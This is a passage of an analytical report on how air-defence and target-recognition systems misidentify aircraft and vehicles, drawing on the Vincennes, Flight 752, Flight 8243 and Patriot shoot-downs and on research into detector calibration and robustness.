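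The crew's last resort is to call the aircraft by radio. Silence is ambiguous here too, since the pilot may be on another frequency or may not realise the warning is for him. Following the ship's directions can also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS *Halyburton* challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. The pilot of British Airways Flight 147 acknowledged the call, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

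### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Whether to believe an alarm depends on how common attackers are, as well as on how good the classifier is. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other aircraft. If a share *p* of all tracks is hostile, the chance that a flagged track is hostile is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

A classifier that flags 99% of attackers and 0.1% of harmless aircraft can still be wrong about most of the aircraft it flags if attackers are rare. If 1 in 10,000 of a million tracks beside a busy civil airway is hostile, it flags 99 of the 100 attackers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless aircraft, so only 9% of its flags are right. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, as might happen in the middle of an air battle, it flags 99,000 attackers and 900 harmless aircraft, so 99% of its flags are right.

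The classifier is equally good in wartime and beside the airway, and each airliner runs the same 1-in-1,000 risk of being wrongly flagged. But a flag is much less trustworthy beside the airway. A crew that had learned in wartime to fire on every flag would be wrong there about ten times in eleven. To make 99% of flags there right, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1 in 1,000 airliners to 1 in a million.

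The Gulf in 1988 was close to the first setting. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the control centre in Oman in a single week that July. With a 0.1% error rate, the classifier would have flagged nearly two airliners a week. Iran had rarely sent aircraft to attack ships since August 1986, and two F-4s made the last confirmed attack before the shoot-down, on 2 February. In the five months after that attack, the classifier would have flagged about 39 airliners at that rate, so the two F-4s would make up roughly one flag in twenty. This estimate is rough because not every flight came near a warship, and counting the F-4s that flew against American ships in April would raise the attackers' share somewhat.

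Crews who judged by their own radio challenges would have thought airliners were rare. In the month before the attack, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews presumably challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the count left out the hundreds of airliners they recognised without trouble.

A captain in battle should assume that an aircraft is more likely to be an attacker than it would be in peacetime, but it is hard to know how much more likely. Several suspicious signs can also have a single innocent cause. An airliner that has just taken off late from an airfield shared with the air force will be low, off schedule, and coming from a military base. A program that treats these as three independent signs of an attack counts the same late departure three times.

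Settings that suit a war at sea can be dangerous near an airport. If a system treats unidentified aircraft as enemies by default, each airliner must be identified as civilian before it comes within range, and there may be only minutes to do so. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

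### Iran Air Flight 655

At 10:13 local time on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* opened fire on Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes behind schedule. Iran's air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14s there. The airliner's route passed almost directly over the *Vincennes*.

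The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and can follow many aircraft at once. Aegis detected the airliner almost immediately, at 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres). An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing procedure. The ship's data tapes show that from then on the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor. The airliner answered IFF (identification friend or foe) queries only in Mode III, with code 6760, which the control tower had assigned.

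The crew began to misidentify the airliner at about 10:20, when the sailor responsible for identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The sailor's IFF set accepted replies only from a window around a chosen spot, and the window did not follow a moving aircraft. He had placed it on the airliner at take-off and left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty thought that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there and reached the ship through ducting.

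Another operator then queried the airliner again and received only a Mode III response, but the F-14 label stayed and appeared on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors later recalled identifying the aircraft as a flight for Muslim pilgrims. They thought they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, and turned his attention elsewhere.

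The *Vincennes* repeatedly warned the aircraft on the military and civil distress frequencies. On the military frequency, the crew addressed it as an Iranian fighter. Fogarty believed the pilot was probably too busy climbing and dealing with two sets of air traffic controllers to listen to the civil frequency.

Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Toward the end, a petty officer began calling out, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. Rogers fired two missiles when it was about 10 miles away. They struck the airliner at 13,500 feet (4,100 metres), and all 290 people aboard died. Rogers had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the threat.

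The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it, but several crew members remembered it descending, as the following comparison from Fogarty shows. The recollections come from different people, and other crew members recalled the correct figures.

| Distance from the ship | Height on the Aegis tapes | Height a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
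| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of the crew recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. The radar did measure this, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell. The crew may have misremembered the reading as coming before the launch. Such an error can't explain the warnings shouted during the approach, which have several competing explanations.

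Navy medical officers who examined the case proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which the crew, once they believed that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. *Machine Failing* cites later studies that put more weight on overload and a poor display. The big screens could not show height, so operators had to read it from a small numerical panel on their consoles. The panel did not indicate whether the height was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading and subtract. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. A tired sailor could also have read out the distance, which was decreasing, as the height.

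Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, but the *Sides* had numbered it 4131, and Aegis switched to that number without alerting anyone. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which 4474 was then reassigned to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have heard about that aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

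Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between ships because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. But Dotterway's concern is the airliner's old number, 4474, and Fogarty's own timeline partly supports her. At about 10:22 an operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was then flying at about 360 knots, but crew members later remembered its speed as 445. Still, a five-second lookup by one operator hardly accounts for a different man's repeated reports of a descent. The explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably true.

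The first public statements repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes later contradicted him on all three points.

A fully automatic Aegis would have avoided two of the crew's errors. Its computers matched IFF replies to tracks and never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner, and they correctly recorded its climb throughout. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". But software that took its replies from the misplaced IFF window would have repeated the sailor's mistake.

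In his review of the inquiry, Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He argued that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have had to treat the airliner the same way, because it would still have been an unidentified, assumed-hostile aircraft that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. He doubted that the reports of a descent were decisive, since they began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers made his choice. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought that the last of these reports might have been pivotal.

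If Crowe was right, correcting the false data would not have saved the airliner, and the outcome would have depended on the firing rule. A program set to attack any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles would have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did. A program that also required a descent, or signals from a fighter's radar, would have let the airliner pass, but it would also have let through an attacker who stayed high with his radar off. Rogers had been warned that F-14s could fly that way.

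### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then put its air defences on high alert for a counterattack. It placed missile units beside Tehran's international airport but left the airspace open and did not warn airlines. Its only precaution was to require military approval before each flight took off, according to *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a report by the Government of Canada's Forensic Team. Shortly after Flight 752 took off for Kyiv, one of those units shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

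The unit was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. Its radar measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to calculate the aircraft's true direction. According to Iran, the unit moved at 04:54 that morning and its crew did not realign it with north. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* describes a move of only about 100 metres. Iran's aviation authority put the resulting error at 107 degrees in a July 2020 factual report, which the German broadcaster DW quoted. Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave 105 degrees.

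The error rotated every direction on the operator's screen by the same angle but left distance, speed and height correct. The airport lay to the southeast, at a bearing of very roughly 135 degrees. Adding the 105-degree error gives 240, which is southwest, towards Iraq. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore looked like an aircraft arriving from the direction in which Iran had just fired its missiles. The misalignment did not affect the unit's aim, presumably because the same radar tracked the airliner and guided the missiles, so the two errors cancelled.

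The operator had orders not to fire without permission from the air-defence coordination centre. According to Janes (2020), a defence publisher, the unit tried to report the aircraft within 30 seconds of detecting it, but recordings indicate that the centre did not receive the message. The centre might have recognised the flight, which it had cleared for take-off four minutes earlier. When no reply came, the operator decided for himself that the aircraft was a threat and fired.

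Almost all of this account comes from Iran, which controlled the evidence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called the account plausible but noted that Iran had supplied no supporting evidence. The Forensic Team, which also used classified intelligence, considered a misalignment likely and found no sign that anyone had ordered the attack. Missile experts told the team that an operator could conceivably make an error of 105 degrees.

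The Forensic Team was less convinced by other parts of Iran's account. Iran had not explained how the move at 04:54 could have caused the misalignment. It also blamed a communications failure, but the team would have expected such a failure to affect other missile units, and Iran had not reported that any of them lost contact. The team found no evidence of jamming. Iranian officers had suggested that the command network was overloaded.

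The Canadian Forensic Team directed its main criticism at the operator's superiors, concluding that a 105-degree error "should have been obvious" to the unit's immediate command, which could compare the unit's reports with the rest of the air-defence network. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that day, eight of them after Iran launched its missiles. The team reasoned that if the misalignment was already present, each of these flights would also have appeared to come from the southwest, and the operator should have asked his command about each one.

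The number of chances command had to catch the error depends on when it began. The team thought it could have lasted up to six hours, the whole time the unit was in place. By Iran's account, it began at 04:54, and FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, counted four departures between then and 05:39. Even four aircraft in a row from an impossible direction should have raised suspicion if the operator reported them, but no public record shows that he did. The finding is therefore stronger as a criticism of how Iran ran its air defences than as an account of what any commander saw. FlightGlobal called it a "hazy aspect" of the case that the unit attacked this flight but not the others that had used the airport.

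An automatic Tor would have made the same error of direction, because its software would have used the same false north as the operator. The operator let the four earlier flights pass, for reasons that Iran has not explained. A program that treated aircraft from the southwest as hostile could have attacked the first of them, so an automatic Tor might well have done more damage.

Software might have prevented the launcher from firing without permission. If the launcher had needed electronic approval from the coordination centre, it would not have fired when the message was lost. But that protection comes from the electronic lock, which engineers could also fit to a launcher with a human operator. A fully autonomous weapon would not have asked for approval, so whether it fired would have depended on what its designers wanted it to do when it lost contact.

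A computer could also have caught the misalignment fairly easily. Most airliners broadcast their positions, which they get from satellite signals, and software that compared those broadcasts with the radar's tracks would have found the same gap of about 105 degrees for every flight. Designers would have to include this check in advance, and it would fail where jamming cut off the satellite signals, as happened to an Azerbaijani airliner four years later.

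### Civilian aircraft since 2024

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. The pilots had already lost satellite navigation, and the aircraft's position broadcasts had stopped, which strongly suggests jamming. A missile then burst near the aircraft, and fragments cut its hydraulic lines. The pilots steered across the Caspian Sea with barely working controls and crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died.

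There is now little doubt that Russia was responsible. Kazakhstan's transport ministry reported in February 2025 that objects from outside had pierced the aircraft, and Azerbaijani officials identified fragments of a missile from a Pantsir-S1, a Russian short-range air-defence system. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that a Russian missile had damaged the aircraft. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced an agreement on compensation and called the strike unintentional.

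It is much less clear how the Russian crew came to fire on an airliner. In July 2025 an Azerbaijani website published a statement attributed to the battery's commander, which had arrived with an anonymous letter. It described bad communications, fog too thick to see the aircraft, and an order to fire from the defence ministry. If the statement is genuine, the mistake was made higher up the chain of command than in Tehran, where the operator acted alone. Russia's jamming, meant to confuse drones, may also have contributed, because it blocked the signal by which a defender could most easily have recognised an airliner.

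With drones over Grozny, an unidentified track was far more likely to be hostile than on an ordinary day. Even a crew whose alarms were right 99% of the time could have shot down this airliner on a false alarm. Closing the airspace before the airliner arrived would have removed that risk. Russian officials said they closed it because of the drones, while Azerbaijan's president complained that they had not done so in time.

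The Aviation Safety Network, which keeps an accident database, counts Flight 8243 as the third major shoot-down of a civilian aircraft linked to armed conflict since 2014, after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and Flight 752. It appears to be the most recent such loss, but the conditions that led to it persist. In September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky warned airlines to stay out of Russian airspace because Ukrainian drone attacks were making it completely dangerous, according to Heute's *Wird komplett gefährlich* (2026).

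In the autumn of 2026, someone attacked the captain of a FlyDubai airliner in the cockpit. CBS News reported in *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain* (2026) that Israel prepared to shoot the aircraft down under a procedure it had long practised. Unlike in cases of mistaken identity, the fear was that an airliner could itself be used as a weapon, which Fogarty had also raised in 1988, and no transponder code or flight plan can show who is at the controls.

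Military aircraft are also still at risk from their own side. Euronews' *US military says downed F-16 'incorrectly targeted' by own side* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the U.S. military acknowledged that friendly forces had "incorrectly targeted" an F-16 shot down near Hormuz.

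## When target-recognition software meets what it was not trained on

The crews in Hormuz and Tehran worked from radar tracks and transponder replies. A drone that hunts vehicles or soldiers usually works from a camera or an infrared sensor, and its target-recognition software was trained on examples. Engineers collect thousands of images and draw a labelled box around every tank or person. A training program then adjusts the millions of numbers in a neural network until the network's boxes and labels mostly match the engineers'. The engineers never write down what a tank looks like, so nobody can look up which features of a picture will make the network label something a tank.

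### From an image to an attack

The trained network, called a detector, produces a list of boxes for each image, each with a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of how detectors perform in new settings, divides detection into three steps. The detector turns pixels into features such as edges and textures, proposes regions that might contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts its box. If it never proposes the region containing a tank, it will miss the tank however well it labels the other regions.

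Most of the boxes that recognition software draws around possible objects have low confidence scores and are wrong, so engineers set a threshold and discard everything below it. In an autonomous weapon, a box that is labeled as the intended type of target, scores above the threshold and lies inside the permitted area can become a target without further checks. Much of the decision to attack therefore depends on a threshold that someone chose before the mission.

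Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, give a rule for choosing that number in cars, and it carries over to weapons. Let *p* be the chance that a detection is real, and λ the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one miss. Acting on the detection has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of λ*p*. It is therefore better to act when

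*p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If a car maker would accept nine needless slowdowns to avoid missing one pedestrian, λ is 9 and the car should slow down whenever the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds 0.1. The threshold rises to 0.99 for a commander who would rather miss 99 tanks than attack one tractor, because λ is then 1/99.

The rule requires a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. In practice, engineers often try several thresholds on test images and keep the one that works best. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, did this for three detectors that find people in the same aerial photographs. They chose thresholds of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99, so a score of 0.7 would pass in two of the detectors and fail in the third.

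### What a score of 0.95 is worth

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. The invented figures below are for a detector that is perfectly calibrated in familiar conditions and badly overconfident in new ones.

| Score | Detections | Correct in familiar conditions | Correct in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 140 (70%) |
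| 0.80 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections. Here it is zero in familiar conditions and (200 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.30)/400, or 0.275, in new ones. Because the scores are the same in both conditions, a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 would attack 200 objects in either case. Its designers would expect 10 of those attacks to be wrong, but in the new conditions 60 would be.

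Neural networks tend to be overconfident, a finding by Guo and others that *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) summarises. Confidence scores can mislead partly because many classifiers divide a total of 1 among the labels they have. If those labels are "tank", "truck" and "car", the classifier will label a combine harvester as one of them, sometimes with a high score.

Engineers can use spare images to measure the gap between a network's confidence scores and its accuracy, then rescale the scores to close it, but the correction holds only for similar images. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a test in which researchers calibrated a network on two collections of handwritten and photographed digits, then gave it a third. The calibration error rose about tenfold, from 1.54 to 16.2. Rescaling also does not improve the detections themselves. Taylor and colleagues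 cite an experiment on foggy street scenes in which rescaling nearly halved the error in the scores, but fog still made the boxes drawn around objects less accurate.

Scores also become too high when targets are rarer than they were in training, because non-targets then make up a larger share of the objects that score highly. If engineers calibrate a detector on images in which half the vehicles are tanks, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a vehicle is a tank. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank, the same score means a chance of only about 8%.

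### Objects and settings missing from the training images

A detector can fail for at least four reasons. The object or setting may be missing from its training images, the sensor may get a poor picture, the network may have learned a cue that only happened to accompany the target, or an enemy may be deceiving the detector.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of how image classifiers handle views missing from their training data. The researchers took detailed 3D models of 30 familiar objects, 20 of them vehicles such as school buses and fire engines, and rendered them against a plain background. Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, correctly labelled 83% of the pictures taken from ordinary angles. The researchers then rotated and moved the objects at random under three kinds of lighting. For the median object, the classifier was right 3.09%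 of the time. Turning an object about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier recognised could be enough to make it fail.

The random poses include buses that are upside down or far away, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how often a classifier would fail on a road. Wrong answers tended to have lower confidence scores than right ones (a median of 0.21 against 0.41), so a threshold would have removed many of them. But many errors scored above 0.7, and across the 30 objects these errors covered 797 different labels.

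Other software had the same weakness. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, two other classifiers trained on the same photographs got over 99% wrong, and a detector trained on a different collection got 75.5% wrong. Retraining one of the classifiers on odd poses cut its error rate on the same objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. It had apparently learned only how the particular buses used in retraining look when tipped over.

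A robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot applied the result to weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), pointing out that overturned vehicles are rare in traffic but typical of a battlefield.

Networks have since become much better at recognizing objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5% on unusual poses, but by only 14.5% for the best network, which was trained on a very large collection of images. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked people and models to choose between two labels for each picture. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9%, the best vision-only network 70.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a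 general-purpose Google model, 97.7%. The test was easier because guessing would have scored 50%, but harder because the researchers had picked nearly half the rotated pictures for having fooled another network. By 2024, at least one model had almost caught up with people, but it runs in a data centre, and a drone without a link can use only the software that fits on board.

Tests of small, fast detectors on military images are less encouraging. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) covers eight families of detectors trained on civilian images. The researchers, mostly from European defence companies and research institutes, ran them on 3,316 unpublished video frames of people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, some in snow and some behind trees. They scored each detector by average precision,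 which runs from 0 to 100% and rewards finding many objects with few false alarms. The best reached 29.3%, even though the task was only to tell people from vehicles. When the boxes drawn around objects had to be placed more accurately, no detector passed 10% on small objects seen from the air.

Some of the detectors' recorded errors were harmless, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss. The detectors were also civilian, and an army would presumably train its own on military images. The researchers concluded that such training is still crucial. Extra training on civilian drone footage was a poor substitute. It raised the best detector's score on aerial images from 18.7% to 25.8% but cut its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7% to 21.9%.

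In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) show how much precision a detector can lose in a new setting. They trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images from drones, most of which flew at 80 to 120 metres. Its average precision was 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar collection from elsewhere, and 25.6 on a collection filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Adding about 1,000 real infrared images from the low-altitude collection to the training set raised the low-altitude score to 52.3, with no loss on the original images.

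An army entering new territory may not have those thousand images. The researchers also tried converting ordinary colour photographs of the new setting into artificial infrared images, and the best mixture reached 41.6, a little over half the improvement from real images. The Pentagon's Maven software, which searches drone and satellite footage for objects of interest, also needed local images. ARI, an American policy group, reports that Maven was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added images taken there. ARI cites a podcast interview and gives no accuracy figures.

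### Dusk, dust and glare

Target-recognition software can also miss a familiar object in a familiar place because the sensor gets a poor picture. Vinaykumar and Kamasani took aerial photographs of people in open country and simulated nine problems, including smoke, dust, rain and darkness. Their three detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people in the original photographs, but none in a simulated dim dusk. Dust was worse than smoke that reduced the contrast by nearly the same amount. One detector found 39% of the people through heavy smoke and 6% through heavy dust. Both authors give a high school as their affiliation, but they released their code and all their results, so anyone can check them.

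The detectors did just as badly on real night images, finding 2 of 759 people. Those images showed lit city streets, so the unfamiliar setting probably explains part of the failure. Training on darkened photographs let the detectors find 6% to 19% of the people in the simulated dusk. On the real night images, the best retrained detector found 4 people instead of 2.

Lowering the detection threshold recovers some missed objects but adds false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that with a threshold set on clear days to miss no more than 20% of objects, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A driver-assistance system could hardly work with that many, and a weapon that attacked everything it detected certainly could not.

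A weapon that fails to detect a target usually doesn't attack. Failing to detect civilians is much more dangerous. If a weapon must hold fire when its software detects civilians nearby, it is free to attack when the software detects no one, whether the street is deserted or just too dark to see anyone. Some conditions also make software detect targets that aren't there. Simulated glare from sunlight on water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 over the same set of images.

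Newer models work better in bad weather. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models that match pictures to written descriptions could identify 18 types of military vehicle. In clear pictures, an early model identified 34.8% of the vehicles correctly and the best recent one identified 88.5%. The researchers then covered the pictures with increasing amounts of artificial snow, from none to total. Averaged over all those levels, accuracy works out at about 13% for the early model and 63% for the recent one.

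Their results also show that testing in good weather can exaggerate progress. Brief extra training on military vehicles raised another model's accuracy in clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its average accuracy in snow, calculated the same way, rose only from about 30% to 32%.

### Accidental cues and deliberate deception

A network learns whatever separates the labelled images, and that may not be the target. If every training photograph of a missile launcher shows it on a concrete pad, the pad is as good a clue as the launcher. The network may then miss a launcher in a wood and flag a fuel truck on concrete. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers could sometimes name an object even after it was removed from the picture, so Alcorn and colleagues used a plain background. In the military vehicle tests, van Woerden and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affected one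 model's answer. In clear pictures these parts were on the vehicle, but when artificial rain covered 70% of the picture, most were in the background.

Ordinary testing misses this fault if the test images come from the same source, because the launchers in them stand on concrete too. Such correlations are hard to avoid even in careful work. In the video that Liezenga and colleagues used, all the aerial footage came from a site in France and all the ground footage from Norway, which they acknowledge makes it hard to separate the effects of viewpoint and location. A detector trained on the same footage could easily have learned to associate snow with a view from the ground.

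An enemy can look for the cases that a detector gets wrong and present them on purpose, so the detector's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how it will perform against deception. Decoys and camouflage are old forms of such deception. Learned detectors are also vulnerable to markings that would hardly distract a person. ARI mentions experiments in which a few pieces of tape made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit. An enemy could also tamper with the training images, and tests that use the same tampered collection would not reveal it. *ARMOR* (2026) proposes a defence against printed patches that fool aerial detectors, and describes such defences as understudied.

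### Rejecting, cross-checking and holding fire

One defence is to measure how much an image differs from the training images and refuse to label it if the difference is too great. Alcorn and colleagues objected that a self-driving car cannot just reject an image of an overturned bus, because it still has to avoid the bus. A weapon can usually reject an unfamiliar image and fly on. The simplest version needs no learning. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the ambient light on the aircraft and not relying on the detector when it is too dark. Fog is harder to detect, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify it from the camera alone.

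Rejecting unfamiliar images helps only if the images the network would get wrong look unusual. The network misidentifies a fuel truck on a concrete pad because it looks like the training images, and a good decoy is designed to look like them. A strict filter may also reject most images of a real battlefield, with its smoke and wrecked vehicles, and commanders will then be tempted to loosen it.

Another defence is to attack only when two different kinds of sensor agree. Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor each mistake 1 harmless vehicle in 100 for a target. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 10,000. But if 1 harmless vehicle in 200 is mistaken for a target by both, perhaps because it is a civilian truck with a military shape and a warm engine, the pair will be wrong at least 50 times as often. Requiring agreement also misses more real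 targets. If each sensor independently detects 90% of them, both will detect the same target only 81% of the time.

The benefit of using two sensors depends on how often they fail together. An infrared sensor can compensate for a camera that fails in the dark, but a rule that requires the two to agree will then stop nearly all attacks. The software must also establish that both sensors are looking at the same object. When Eker and colleagues aligned colour and infrared images, they discarded pairs most often because the colour image was too dark to match. *AVID* (2026) provides paired aerial images that researchers can use to study joint failures by degrading either sensor's image or both. Even if both sensors detect a truck, their agreement does not establish whose it is.

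The remaining defence is to hold fire when the score is low, which works only as well as the score is calibrated. An uncrewed weapon has an advantage here because its owner can risk losing it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis for "tactical patience", in which the weapon moves closer to get a better view of the target, at the risk of being shot down. This suits a slow drone better than a gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

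Moving closer should help with small, distant objects, which were the hardest for every detector that Liezenga and colleagues tried, but it also changes the view. Eker and colleagues trained a detector mostly on images taken from 80 to 120 metres up, and it did worst on images from 5 to 20 metres. A drone with that software could therefore identify a vehicle less reliably after descending for a better look.

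## What human operators catch and what they miss

The case for keeping a person in control of a weapon depends on that person noticing a mistake and stopping the attack, which sometimes happens. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E fighters set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130, which an officer in the aircraft steers using video from an infrared camera in the weapon's nose. The crew had aimed it at coordinates from headquarters and had not yet seen the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer called out, "I'm ditching in this field," and steered the weapon into empty ground several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the unmistakable outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

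Scharre uses this episode to separate three jobs that a person can do. An *essential operator* is someone without whom the weapon would miss. A *moral agent* judges whether the target is worth the harm the attack may do. A *fail-safe* watches for malfunctions or changed circumstances and stops the attack. The F-15E crew did all three, but engineers can automate the first job and leave the other two to people. A satellite-guided bomb needs no essential operator, but a crew that can see the target can still call off the attack if the bomb has a radio link.

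A few weeks later, in the same campaign, a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards (460 metres) away, as robotics professor Missy Cummings describes in Technology and Society. The bomb went where its crew had sent it, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the error. A live picture might not have helped, because an embassy can look like any other office building and be much harder to recognise than a steeple.

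### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot, the American air-defence system whose clock error let a Scud through at Dhahran, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years in Army air defence, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much more likely to misidentify a target. But it kept an automatic mode that gave operators few points at which to influence an attack.

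The Army's confidence in Patriot's automatic mode came from the 1991 Gulf War. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) notes that a congressional report put the success rate below 9%. After the war, the Army cut its crews' training and staffed batteries with less experienced people. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, but he persuaded nobody.

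Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

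The British board of inquiry found weaknesses in almost everything that should have protected the Tornado. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The aircraft's IFF set also had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the set before engine start, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight.

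Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The Ministry of Defence concluded that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

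Some of these weaknesses were already known. A Pentagon advisory board noted that poor IFF performance had shown up in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

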